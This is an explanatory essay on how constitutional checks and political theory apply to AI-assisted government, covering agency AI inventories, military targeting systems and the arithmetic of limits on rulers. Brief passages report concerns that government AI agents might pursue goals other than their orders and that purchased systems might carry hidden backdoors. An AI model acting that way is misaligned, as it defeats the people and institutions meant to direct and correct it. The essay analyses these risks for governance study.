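# Constitutional safeguards for governments that use AI, designed for bad rulers

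## What is AI-assisted government, and what are the checks on it?

In AI-assisted government, AI systems draft, recommend, decide or carry out a substantial part of official work. Tax offices, welfare ministries and armies already use AI this way to some extent. Constitutional safeguards, which are much older, consist of checks, meaning powers that let one person or body block, expose, correct or reverse what another does. The people who designed these safeguards often assumed that office-holders would be bad. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, advised writing a constitution as if every office-holder served only private interest. A bad ruler in this sense has selfish motives, poor judgment or both, so the term covers some well-meaning people as well as tyrants.

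The designers also assumed, mostly without saying so, that a ruler's orders would pass through other people. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that American checks may rest on technological assumptions that AI will overturn. They describe a president who commands a mass of compliant software instead of overseeing a fragmented bureaucracy. They offer this as a hypothesis about where the technology leads if nobody takes countermeasures, and they concede that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. The danger depends partly on what governments hand over to AI.

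### Advising, deciding, acting

An AI system is advisory when an official still makes the decision. Machine-learning models help the US Internal Revenue Service choose which tax returns to audit, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). Their ranking affects whose return an examiner opens, but nobody owes money because of the ranking alone.

A system decides a case when it applies rules that people set earlier and no official looks at the case before the result takes effect. For example, software could renew a taxi licence after checking that the fee has arrived, the insurance is valid, and there is no suspension on file. The driver would deal with a person only if something went wrong.

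An AI agent is a system that performs the steps of an official's order by itself, using tools such as databases, email or other software. In October 2026 Japan's Digital Agency added one to Gennai, a platform open to about 180,000 government employees, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform*. A civil servant uploads the audio of a meeting, and the agent writes and translates the minutes without further instruction. Writing minutes poses little risk, but a government could use the same arrangement to freeze bank accounts. This is why Kannan, in *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*, treats correct answers as only part of the problem. Someone must also decide what the agent has authority to do and who answers for it.

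The line between advising and deciding is blurry because it depends on what the official does with the advice. Officials who approve every recommendation unread have handed over the decision, even if the formal procedure leaves it with them. US rules face this difficulty because they attach extra safeguards to "high-impact" uses, and a use counts as high-impact only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, calls that definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Agencies have listed 110 uses that they presumed to be high-impact and then determined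 were not.

Staff shortages push agencies towards less human involvement in AI decisions. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October that his department no longer had enough people to do this. He wants AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. This is one official's view, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended the human in the loop at the same event. But Rojas's reason is budgetary, and many other agencies have the same problem.

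### How far governments have gone by late 2026

As far as public records show, most government AI still gives advice or does clerical work, and governments are only starting to use agents. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, in an inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, published in April 2026. Estimates of the growth since 2024 differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from a 2024 base of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting, which is how NASA's spokeswoman explained the agency's rise from 18 reported uses to 425.

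Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development were in the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact. For more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use, they left out some of the information on safeguards that OMB requires.

The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use off-the-shelf commercial AI products instead of listing every use. Ordinary office use relies largely on such products. More than three quarters of the large agencies reported deploying at least one major chatbot in 2025, according to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop. Other governments have announced bigger plans. The Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, for example, has set a target of having AI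 agents handle half of government services within two years, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services*.

Military use has gone furthest. The Maven Smart System, which is built around Palantir's software, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites a Washington Post account, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Anthropic's AI model Claude were used together to propose hundreds of targets with coordinates and rank them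 by importance. According to the same account, US authorities used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon has a separate platform for general office work, GenAI.mil, which had more than 2 million users in one week by the official figure reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

Most of these military numbers come from officials with a programme to promote, and the number of users is weak evidence of how much judgement those users have given up. Officially, Maven only advises, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an exceedingly short time to review each target. If the pace is fast enough, approval becomes a formality, and nobody outside the Pentagon can tell from the published figures whether US forces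 reached that point.

### The four checks

Separation of powers divides making, executing and judging law among bodies that can restrain one another. For example, a legislature passes a welfare law and funds it, a ministry pays the benefits, and courts settle disputes. A ruler who wants to do something unlawful therefore needs help from people outside his or her command. Administrative friction is a weaker restraint of the same kind within the executive, because orders pass through many human officials, who add delay and cost and use their own discretion.

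Judicial review is the power of courts to decide whether official acts are lawful and to set them aside. Judges mostly consider whether the official had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure and gave legally acceptable reasons, rather than whether the decision was wise. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that these standards remain tied to human officials even as agencies rely on AI to interpret and execute policy. Judges also need evidence to review a decision. In August 2026, the US National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). If an agency does not save what its system received and produced, a judge may have little to examine.

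An independent audit is an inspection of records and systems by a body that the inspected office does not appoint, pay or instruct. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), for example, works for Congress. In one review of the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies, GAO made 35 recommendations, including that 15 agencies bring their inventories up to standard. It could report the gaps but could not order agencies to fill them. An inventory is a weaker check than an audit because agencies write their own entries and, as Government Executive confirmed, have to report them only to the Office of Management and Budget, which answers to the president.

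A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the power must therefore assemble a majority to keep it, whereas under an ordinary statute its opponents must assemble one to repeal it. This matters most when a ruler wants to keep the power.

Suppose a welfare ministry runs an AI system that reviews housing benefit and can stop payments without an official's approval. It stops payments to Rosa Lind, a cleaner, because it counted one payment of back pay as a permanent raise. The legislature set the income limit for the benefit, and the ministry may not lower it by changing the software, because that would amount to making law. Ms Lind goes to court. The judge finds that the statute requires the ministry to look at regular income and to hear the claimant before it decides. The judge sets the decision aside and orders a new one.

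The judgment helps one household. The national auditor then samples 2,000 stopped payments and finds the same misreading in 300. The auditor cannot restore any payments, but reports the finding to the legislature. The legislature had allowed the ministry to stop payments without an official's approval for only three years. When that period ends, the minister must ask for the power again, and the members can consider the judgment and the audit when they decide. If they do nothing, an official must again sign each stoppage.

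For these checks to work, Ms Lind has to learn why her money stopped and find a lawyer. The ministry has to have kept the records, the auditor has to get access to the system, and enough members have to care.

How well these checks work depends partly on the form of government. In a presidential system such as the United States, voters choose the president separately from the legislature and for a fixed term. Congress can refuse to provide money or pass laws, but it can remove a president early only by impeachment, which is slow and rarely succeeds. Repealing a power over the president's veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a sunset clause, which makes the power expire unless it is renewed, is especially useful there. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister needs the continuing support of a majority in parliament, which can dismiss the government by a vote of no confidence. This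 can be the stronger check when a leader's own party turns against them. Usually the party stays loyal, so the government controls the legislature's votes and can easily renew an expiring power. Courts, auditors, the opposition and a permanent civil service then matter more as checks. The powers of courts also vary by country. German constitutional judges can strike down a statute, while British judges can overturn a minister's decision but not an Act of Parliament.

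### Accuracy, obedience and restraint

People discussing government AI often confuse three separate questions: whether the AI works, whether it obeys its operator, and whether anything restrains the operator. Constitutional safeguards mainly address the third.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, but a headline figure can still be misleading. According to FedTech, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses software to speed up disability claims, reported that it got 94% of individual issues right but only 83% of whole claims. That gap is about what we would expect if a typical claim contained three issues and errors were independent, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is roughly 0.83. The figures do not separate the software's mistakes from the staff's. Obedience is harder to measure. An agent might pursue something other than its orders. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility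 that systems the government buys might contain hidden backdoors that make them misbehave under certain conditions.

On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor, press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while former officials say that the AI systems in this war largely performed as programmed. If that is right, the problem was that people trusted wrong information, not that the AI disobeyed. Restraint is a separate issue. The Pentagon investigated its own strike and had not released the findings nearly nine months later. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, and that it matters much less whether a human or a machine gave it.

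Better technology does not restrain a government and could make restraining it harder. If Ms Lind's minister ordered the system to stop housing benefit in districts that voted for the opposition, an inaccurate system would hit many of the wrong households, while an accurate and obedient one would stop payments to the intended households the same day. Human staff might refuse or tell a newspaper, but O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect AI systems to do either unless someone requires it. One response is law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse actions that would break specified laws, even under orders.

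A capable executive is not a bad thing in itself, as O'Keefe and colleagues also say. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They fear that a state could become despotic by using it for surveillance and control, or lose the ability to govern at all by falling behind private groups that have the same technology. Safeguards that slow a bad ruler will sometimes slow a good one too, and if Bullock and colleagues are right, the harm could be serious.

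## Why design a constitution for bad rulers?

Limits on power hinder good rulers as well as bad ones, so anyone who defends them has to explain why the protection is worth having. The best-known explanation is the knave assumption, which Hume set out in "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741), collected in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. He argued that the designer of a government should assume every office-holder is selfish and arrange the government so that private interest leads even a knave to serve the public. Otherwise, citizens' liberty and property depend on the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume considered no protection at all.

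Hume also said the assumption was false. He admitted that it seemed strange for a maxim to be true in politics and false in fact, and he attributed this to people behaving worse in groups. A concern for honour keeps most of them fairly honest in private life, but a party member can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps the party, and he soon stops caring what his opponents think. *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) explains this in economic terms. A trader who cheats bears the whole loss of reputation himself, while a politician who cheats for his party shares the loss with every other member. Majority voting makes the problem worse, because if 51 members of a 100-member assembly follow their own interest, the assembly acts as it would if all 100 did.

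None of this shows that a president or a king will behave like a knave. Hume's worry about single rulers was that they vary so much. He thought one large assembly would be about as able and honest as the next, but the Crown's power rests with one person, who may be much more ambitious or capable than the last monarch. The same powers can be too great for one ruler and too small for another. Nobody can rewrite the constitution for each new ruler, so its limits have to suit rulers its writers will never meet.

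In *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) give a simpler defence of assuming something false. Someone who wants a house chooses a builder with a good reputation and probably expects no trouble. The lawyer still drafts the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant for that situation. Brennan and Buchanan add that this does not settle whether to pay for a contract at all. If nearly all builders were honest and the lawyer charged a fortune, it might be better to go without one.

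### Setting interests against each other

Hume judged a government by asking whether its division of power made the separate interest of each body agree with the public's. By this test, the British constitution of his day should have collapsed. The House of Commons alone could grant money, the king's veto had become a formality, and the House of Lords could not hold out without the Crown's support. The Commons could have taken the Crown's powers one at a time by attaching a condition to every grant. Hume thought Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that outcome.

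Hume argued that the House of Commons had not seized more power because doing so would have been against the interests of most of its members. The Crown had many offices to give away, so members who hoped for one had a reason to vote with the Crown. Together with the honest members, they were numerous enough to protect the constitution. Hume's opponents called this corruption. He defended the use of offices and honours, though not private bribes, and thought the real question was how much of this influence was safe.

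Farrant and Paganelli read this as a system in which each member's knavery checks the knavery of the whole House. They contrast it with Buchanan's approach, which relies on constitutional rules and therefore, they argue, needs angels to write and enforce them. This is a serious criticism of Buchanan, since a rule has no effect unless somebody has a reason to obey it. But it also applies in part to Hume, because the majority in his explanation depends on the "honest and disinterested part of the house" as well as on knaves.

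Among the American founders, Alexander Hamilton took the maxim directly from Hume, according to the National Constitution Center's introduction to *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*. James Madison turned the idea into a design for a whole government. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he wrote that men would need no government if they were angels, and that a government of angels would need no controls. A government of men must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. To control itself, it needs branches that each have the legal power to resist the others and leaders with a personal motive to use that power. A senator who enjoys being important, for instance, has a selfish reason to defend the Senate's powers against the president.

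Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. Because the legislature is naturally the strongest branch in a republic, he would split it into two houses that voters choose in different ways. The states and the federal government would also watch each other. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison argued that a big country contains so many interests that a majority with a shared wish to oppress the rest will seldom form. If one does, its members will find it hard to see their own strength and act together.

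Historians disagree about how much of this came from Hume. Zubia (2026), in *Beyond Hume*, argues that Madison's teacher at Princeton, John Witherspoon, taught him to put reason and conscience first, and that Madison saw the clash of interests as only a secondary mechanism. Madison's wording partly supports this, since he calls dependence on the people the primary control on government and the rest "auxiliary precautions". But he denies in *The Federalist 10* that moral or religious motives can restrain a group that has both the wish and the opportunity to oppress others. The case for the precautions holds on either reading, because someone who expects virtue from most citizens can still want a safeguard in case it fails.

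In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace, Immanuel Kant argued that even a race of devils could solve the problem of organising a state, "if only they are intelligent". He was answering the many people who said that a republic would suit only a nation of angels. Each devil wants general laws because they help to keep him alive, but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A good constitution makes these private intentions block one another, so that the devils behave in public as though they did not have them. Kant expected morals to improve under such a constitution, but some critics fear that rules written for knaves crowd out virtue.

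### Bad motives and bad judgement

Kant's devils have bad motives but good judgement. Each one knows his own interests, sees that the others will stop him, and gives up. A stupid devil might attack anyway and ruin everyone, including himself. Setting ambition against ambition restrains such rulers much less, because it works by changing what a ruler has reason to do, and they are bad at recognising those reasons.

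Bad judgement and corruption are hard to separate in real people. Madison wrote that nobody may judge his own case, because his interest would certainly bias his judgement and quite probably corrupt his integrity. Even an honest minister who has staked her career on a new system can misread the evidence that it is failing.

The minister whose software stops housing benefit might have ordered it to stop payments in districts that voted for the opposition, or he might believe a faulty fraud model and be stopping payments to the same families in good faith. The families lose the same money either way. The threat of prison might deter him if he is punishing opponents, but it means little if he thinks he is catching fraudsters. Showing him the error might be enough to change his mind if he is honest, but not if he already knows what he is doing.

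Karl Popper's argument covers both ministers. Popper was replying to Plato, who asked who should rule and wanted philosopher-kings whose knowledge would also keep them incorruptible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. In chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper objected to the question itself. *Who Should Decide?* (2010) summarises his point that a government whose goodness and wisdom people can rely on is hard to find, so institutions should keep a bad one from doing too much damage. A later passage by Popper, quoted in *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'*, refers to "incompetent and dishonest rulers". Classicists have found errors in Popper's account of Plato, but the question of how institutions can limit the damage bad rulers do does not depend on them.

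Giving the people final authority instead of a ruler does not solve the problem either. In his notes to the chapter, Popper (1945) observed that a majority may vote for a tyrant, and that any theory that gives some person or group final authority faces a similar difficulty. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) therefore defended elections on the narrower ground that majority voting, though majorities are often wrong, is the best method so far invented for removing a government without bloodshed. He also rejected benevolent dictatorship because even a kind dictator takes away other people's responsibility for their own affairs.

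These writers between them propose five kinds of remedy, which work differently against bad motives and bad judgement.

| Remedy | Against bad motives | Against bad judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: choose better rulers | Weak, because candidates hide their aims | Better, because candidates have a record, though it may not predict how they handle new problems |
| Limits on power | Strong, unless the ruler can get round them | Strong, because they keep mistakes small |
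| Detection: find out what the ruler has done | Hard, because the ruler conceals it | Easier, because the ruler has less to hide and may want to know |
| Removal | Deters misconduct, but the ruler may refuse to go | Ends a run of mistakes, but seldom deters a ruler who expects to succeed |
| Reversibility: keep it possible to undo decisions | The ruler will try to make gains permanent | Strong, if somebody notices the mistake in time |

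Madison had some hope that elections would select good rulers. He reasoned that if the proportion of suitable people is the same everywhere, a large republic has more of them to choose from for each seat, and a candidate who needs many votes will find it harder to win by trickery. But he conceded that people with "sinister designs" may win votes by intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters. Brennan and Buchanan are more pessimistic. They compare political office to a monopoly that the state auctions. The highest bidder will probably be someone who plans to exploit the monopoly fully. Similarly, the people who fight hardest for office will tend to be those who most want power over others. A selection process can therefore produce rulers with worse motives than choosing names at random would.

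Popper opposed proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes, because he cared most about whether voters could remove a government. He argued that where coalitions are normal, a leader whom voters have rejected can stay in office by finding a small coalition partner. He preferred something close to a two-party system, in which an election clearly decides whether the government stays. But a party that governs alone has no coalition partner to stop it, so making governments easier to remove can weaken the limits on their power between elections.

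Unlike the other remedies, limits and reversibility do not require anyone to work out what is wrong with the ruler. A rule that the ministry must keep paying until an official has heard the claimant protects the family from both ministers. If the payments stop anyway, back pay can repair much of the damage, but it will not return a flat the family has lost.

### When are limits worth their cost?

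Farrant and Paganelli compare two mistakes a designer can make. Rules designed for knaves are either unnecessary or somewhat inefficient if the rulers turn out to be angels, but the losses are large if the designer plans for angels and gets knaves. Brennan and Buchanan use the example of monopoly to try to show why the losses are so uneven.

Suppose half of all monopolists cut output to the level that earns them the most, and the other half, out of public spirit, produce as much as a competitive market would. On average, monopolists then make half the full cut. An analyst who calculates the damage from this average cut will get a quarter of the full damage, because with a straight demand curve the damage grows with the square of the cut. The true average is twice that, because half the monopolists do the full damage and the rest do none. To get the right figure from one imaginary monopolist,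 the analyst would have to assume about 71% of the full cut, since 0.71 squared is roughly a half.

Brennan and Buchanan conclude that a designer should assume rulers will be worse than average, though not necessarily as bad as possible. They believe this holds for institutions in general, but nobody has measured how the harm grows as rulers get worse. The claim seems right for wars and purges, because a later, better ruler can't undo the deaths. It is less obviously right when an unusually good ruler could prevent a catastrophe if the rules allowed it.

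Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose a good ruler with unlimited power is worth +10 to the country and a bad one −100. Limits reduce the good ruler's value to +7 and the bad ruler's harm to −10. If the chance of a bad ruler is p, the expected values are:

- unlimited power: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- limited power: 7(1 − p) − 10p = 7 − 17p

The two are equal when 3 = 93p, so limits are better once the chance of a bad ruler exceeds about 3.2%. At a chance of 10%, unlimited power is worth −1 and limited power +5.3. More generally, the threshold is the value lost to limits under a good ruler (here 3) divided by the sum of that loss and the harm the limits prevent under a bad one (here 90).

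AI could change these payoffs in several ways, and they do not all favour limits.

| Situation | Unlimited power: good / bad ruler | Limited power: good / bad ruler | Limits win if the chance of a bad ruler exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | +10 / −100 | +7 / −10 | 3.2% |
| AI adds more harm than benefit | +20 / −1,000 | +14 / −100 | 0.7% |
| AI multiplies every payoff by ten | +100 / −1,000 | +70 / −100 | 3.2% |
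| AI lets a bad ruler get round the limits | +20 / −1,000 | +14 / −990 | 37.5% |
| Limits leave a good ruler too weak to prevent a disaster | +20 / −1,000 | −80 / −100 | 10% |

AI strengthens the case for limits only if it increases the harm they prevent by a larger factor than the good they block. If it does, the threshold can become so low that nobody needs a precise estimate of p. At a threshold of 0.7%, a supporter of unlimited power would have to be more than 99.3% sure of getting a good ruler. Higher stakes alone, which people often cite as the reason AI makes safeguards more important, are not enough. In the row where every payoff grows tenfold, the factor of ten cancels out and the threshold does not move.

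The last two rows show how the argument could fail. If a bad ruler can use AI to get round the limits, the limits protect almost nobody but have nearly the same drawbacks as before. The row in which limits leave a good ruler too weak reflects the worry of Bullock, Hammond and Krier that a state could fall behind private groups and lose the ability to govern. In that row, limits are still the better choice if the chance of a bad ruler is above 10%, but by a much smaller margin. Many people would accept that the chance is that high in many countries.

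Defenders of limits sometimes appeal instead to the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin favours limited power in every row of the table, whatever the chance of a bad ruler. That includes the row in which limits barely work, where they lose 6 points under a good ruler and save 10 under a bad one. If the chance of a bad ruler were 1%, limits would lower the expected value in that row from about 9.8 to about 4, and maximin would still favour them. The rule has some appeal when nobody can estimate the chances and the worst outcome is permanent, but it sets no maximum on how much a society should give up for a slightly better worst case. Brennan and Buchanan's defence of Hume's maxim does not need maximin, although the maxim can sound like it. They assume citizens with no special dislike of risk and rely entirely on the uneven size of the harms.

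Much then depends on p, which is hard to estimate. The auction argument suggests that bad motives are more common among rulers than among the public. Brennan and Buchanan describe a game in which a mildly unselfish player cooperates only if she expects about 90% of the others to do the same. A small number of selfish people can therefore make everyone else act selfishly in self-defence. For the same reason, a decent party that expects its opponents to abuse power might seize it first.

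If each new leader independently has a 3% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of the next 25 will be bad is about 53%. This does not change the threshold if the damage ends when the bad leader leaves. But if a bad leader can abolish elections, the country also loses all the good leaders who would have come later, and −100 is far too small a loss to assume.

In *Liberty by Design* (2025), Jordan Ezra Fisher, a programmer who writes about AI and democracy, similarly advises readers to assume that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and to design a government in which democracy would survive it. He points out that many human leaders are known to have abused power, while nobody knows whether AI systems will share human aims. He thinks automation makes seizing power easier and more rewarding, because a leader no longer needs employees and soldiers who might refuse. If the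 prize is bigger, then by the auction argument the people who want it most will try harder to win office, which would raise p as well as the harm.

Fisher also expects AI to help rulers escape the limits on their power. He thinks new laws will not control an executive with superintelligent AI unless legislatures and courts have their own AI to oversee the executive. His advice about elections is persuasive regardless of his technical forecasts, because voters have chosen would-be tyrants before. But his estimate of the harm depends on those forecasts, especially on governments automating work that officials and soldiers do now.

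Bad rulers include well-meaning people who make dangerous mistakes, as well as would-be tyrants. Suppose a well-meaning president trusts a mistaken warning of attack and orders an automated army to strike first. Protection against coups would not help, because the president is not trying to seize power. Limits on the president's orders might help, such as a rule that the army must wait for a second approval from someone who has examined the warning independently.

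## Can safeguards against bad rulers do more harm than good?

The arithmetic in favour of limits depended on the assumption that a country's constitution doesn't affect its chance of getting a bad ruler. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argues that a constitution can change that chance. He thinks laws based on distrust weaken citizens' and politicians' desire to behave well, an effect economists call crowding out. He accepts that a constitution has to deter people from exploiting it, but he wants it to also convey a basic trust in them.

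### Does distrust make people worse?

The idea that payment or control can weaken people's own motives comes from psychology. In one example, paying patients in asylums to make their beds left them less willing to do it unpaid. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) gives two reasons. People who feel controlled stop relying on their own motives because the outside pressure is reason enough to act. They also lose self-esteem when nobody acknowledges that they meant well. A rule that people experience as support can instead strengthen their motives.

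The best-known evidence is about nuclear waste. In the early 1990s, before a Swiss referendum on where to put it, two researchers went door to door asking people whether they would accept a dump in their community. *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that about half said yes, although most thought the dump would be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes. When the researchers asked about the same dump with compensation, support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in one survey of 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206, according to *Crowding-out* (Solving for Pattern, 2013). The amount offered made no difference. The original paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997), points out that economists had generally assumed a payment would simply add to the motive of public spirit.

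A survey in which citizens turn down money is weak evidence that a minister will resent an auditor. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, is more relevant because it used a laboratory game to study control rather than payment. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give up as many as he liked. The other, the principal, received two points for every point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either trust him or force him to give up a minimum amount.

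| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given up under control | Average given up under trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Control backfired badly when the minimum was low but had little effect when the minimum was high. But when Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums with 476 people, they mostly found that the resentment was too small to cancel the benefit of control.

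Even the original result is weak evidence about tyrants, because the worst an agent could do in this game was give nothing. He could not take the principal's points or abolish the game. Control lowered the average amount agents gave but raised the minimum, and the minimum matters most in a constitution designed for bad rulers.

The crowding-out effect would also have to be very large to reverse the earlier result. In the starting case, limits would have to raise the chance of a bad ruler from 10% to about 47% before they did as badly as unlimited power. In their survey of the research, Frey and his colleague Reto Jegen claim only that crowding out can outweigh ordinary incentives "in specific cases".

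Frey's evidence on taxes is closer to constitutional design, but it partly undercuts his argument. Swiss cantons differ in how much citizens can decide directly through meetings, referendums and initiatives. Frey and colleagues compared the share of income that taxpayers hid in 1965, 1970 and 1978, allowing for tax rates, fines, audits and several other differences. In the most directly democratic cantons, the share was 7.7 percentage points below the average, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. In the cantons that relied most on representatives, it was 4 points above. Perhaps cantons with more honest taxpayers are more willing to let citizens decide things. But if the constitution is the cause, the evidence supports trusting citizens rather than politicians, because referendums are an extra check that lets voters overrule politicians.

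Defenders of constitutions designed for knaves can also deny that there is much virtue to crowd out. They can argue that politics produces knaves under any constitution, because candidates who tell voters what they want to hear tend to beat candidates who don't. Removing the limits would then leave the same politicians with more opportunities to misbehave. Limits might even improve politicians. A minister who has to publish reasons for each decision gets regular practice in basing decisions on reasons, and an honest colleague is less likely to lose out to a cheat. This argument about how character forms is plausible, but nobody has tested it on governments in the way that Falk and Kosfeld tested the effects of control.

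The crowding out of civic virtue matters more for the staff who work with a government's AI than for the ruler. Frey and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when people deal closely with whoever controls them, and weakest when people help to make the rules. A caseworker whose software times every phone call meets the conditions for the strongest effect almost exactly. The software has no civic virtue to lose, so designers can restrict it with as much distrust as they like.

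Moderate enforcement may be the worst kind. A model by Bohnet and Frey, which they also tested in the laboratory, predicts that people keep a contract when enforcement is strong or weak, but not when it is in between. Moderate enforcement offends people without being strong enough to stop them from cheating. An auditor who demands a lot of paperwork but rarely inspects anything could have the same effect on a ministry.

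### When precautions backfire

A safeguard can also do harm without changing anyone's motives. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014) that constitution writers who guard against one danger often create another. He calls their approach precautionary and would instead weigh all the risks, including those the safeguard causes. Some precautions are futile, some work but put something else of value at risk, and a few increase the danger they were meant to prevent.

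Many Americans of the 1780s wanted the constitution to forbid a standing army in peacetime, since a ruler could turn it against the people. Madison replied in *The Federalist 41* that a government facing a real threat of invasion would break such a ban to save the country, and every later government would then have a precedent for breaking the constitution. A limit that governments will have to break in an emergency may therefore leave a ruler less constrained than having no limit.

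Vermeule applies the same reasoning to the rule that nobody may judge his own case, which Madison also defended. In the United States, Congress sets its own members' pay. This is a conflict of interest, but it protects the separation of powers, because a president who set their pay could punish members who opposed him.

Requiring a second official's approval before an automated army strikes first can prevent mistaken strikes, but it can also block a needed response. Suppose that out of 100 warnings of attack, 98 are false and 2 are real. A president acting alone would strike on both real warnings and on 10 of the false ones. A careful second official would stop 9 of the 10 mistaken strikes, but would also block a quarter of the responses to real attacks, an average of 0.5 per 100 warnings. Under these assumptions, the rule is worth having unless failing to respond is more than 18 times as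 harmful as a mistaken strike.

Now suppose the president becomes careless because he knows somebody else will check, and would order strikes in response to 40 false warnings. If the second official assumes the president has already checked, and stops only half of them, 20 mistaken strikes go ahead, twice as many as with no rule. These numbers are invented, but people make the same mistake when they sign a form because a colleague has already signed it.

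Vermeule's argument works well against people who defend limits by considering only the worst case. It is much weaker against Brennan and Buchanan, who already weigh costs and benefits and find that the uneven size of the harms favours caution. The result also depends on who does the weighing, since a president who may suspend a safeguard whenever he judges that its risks exceed its benefits will often judge that they do. The sensible time to weigh the risks and benefits is when people write the rule, before they know which party will be in office.

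Weighing a safeguard's harms before adopting it can produce better rules. If an official must sign every decision the welfare ministry's software makes, Rosa Lind is better protected from a wrongful stoppage, but she and thousands of others may wait months for a first payment. Requiring a signature only when the software wants to stop or reduce a payment keeps most of the protection. It also lets some overpayments through, and the legislature must decide whether to accept them.

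### The narrow corridor

A state that obeys every safeguard may still fail its citizens by being too weak. Bullock and colleagues take this worry from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe liberty as a narrow corridor. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it crushes society, and on the other an "absent Leviathan", which can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. The state and the groups outside it both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only while each can hold the other back. A new technology can push a country out on either side.

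If private groups adopt powerful AI much faster than the government does, they could hide money, create false identities and generate more activity than officials can follow. A limit that slows only the government would make that worse. Weak government capacity also hurts people in more ordinary ways. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department where software correctly identified fake firms, but there was no procedure for acting on the findings. They also think the US Internal Revenue Service audits so many low-income claimants partly because its old software can only handle simple returns. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

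More capacity has its own dangers, even under a decent government. Many laws are tolerable because nobody enforces them fully. US drivers regularly roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police mostly ignore it. In 2022, regulators had Tesla's driving software recalled for doing the same. Enforcing laws that strictly against people would seem oppressive, although Bullock and colleagues add that it might force legislatures to repair bad laws. They worry most about centralisation. They expect a very few people to end up making the decisions if AI obeys its controllers and nobody has deliberately built in decentralised control.

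They do not conclude that governments should avoid AI. They would leave most of the state's new capacity in place and put safeguards around it:

| Where | What Bullock and colleagues propose | What a bad ruler could do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' data | Technology that lets agencies analyse data without seeing all of it | Order agencies to collect the raw data anyway |
| The AI systems | Tools that show how a system reached its result | Keep the results secret |
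| Government agencies | Officials who supervise AI and answer for what it does | Replace the officials |
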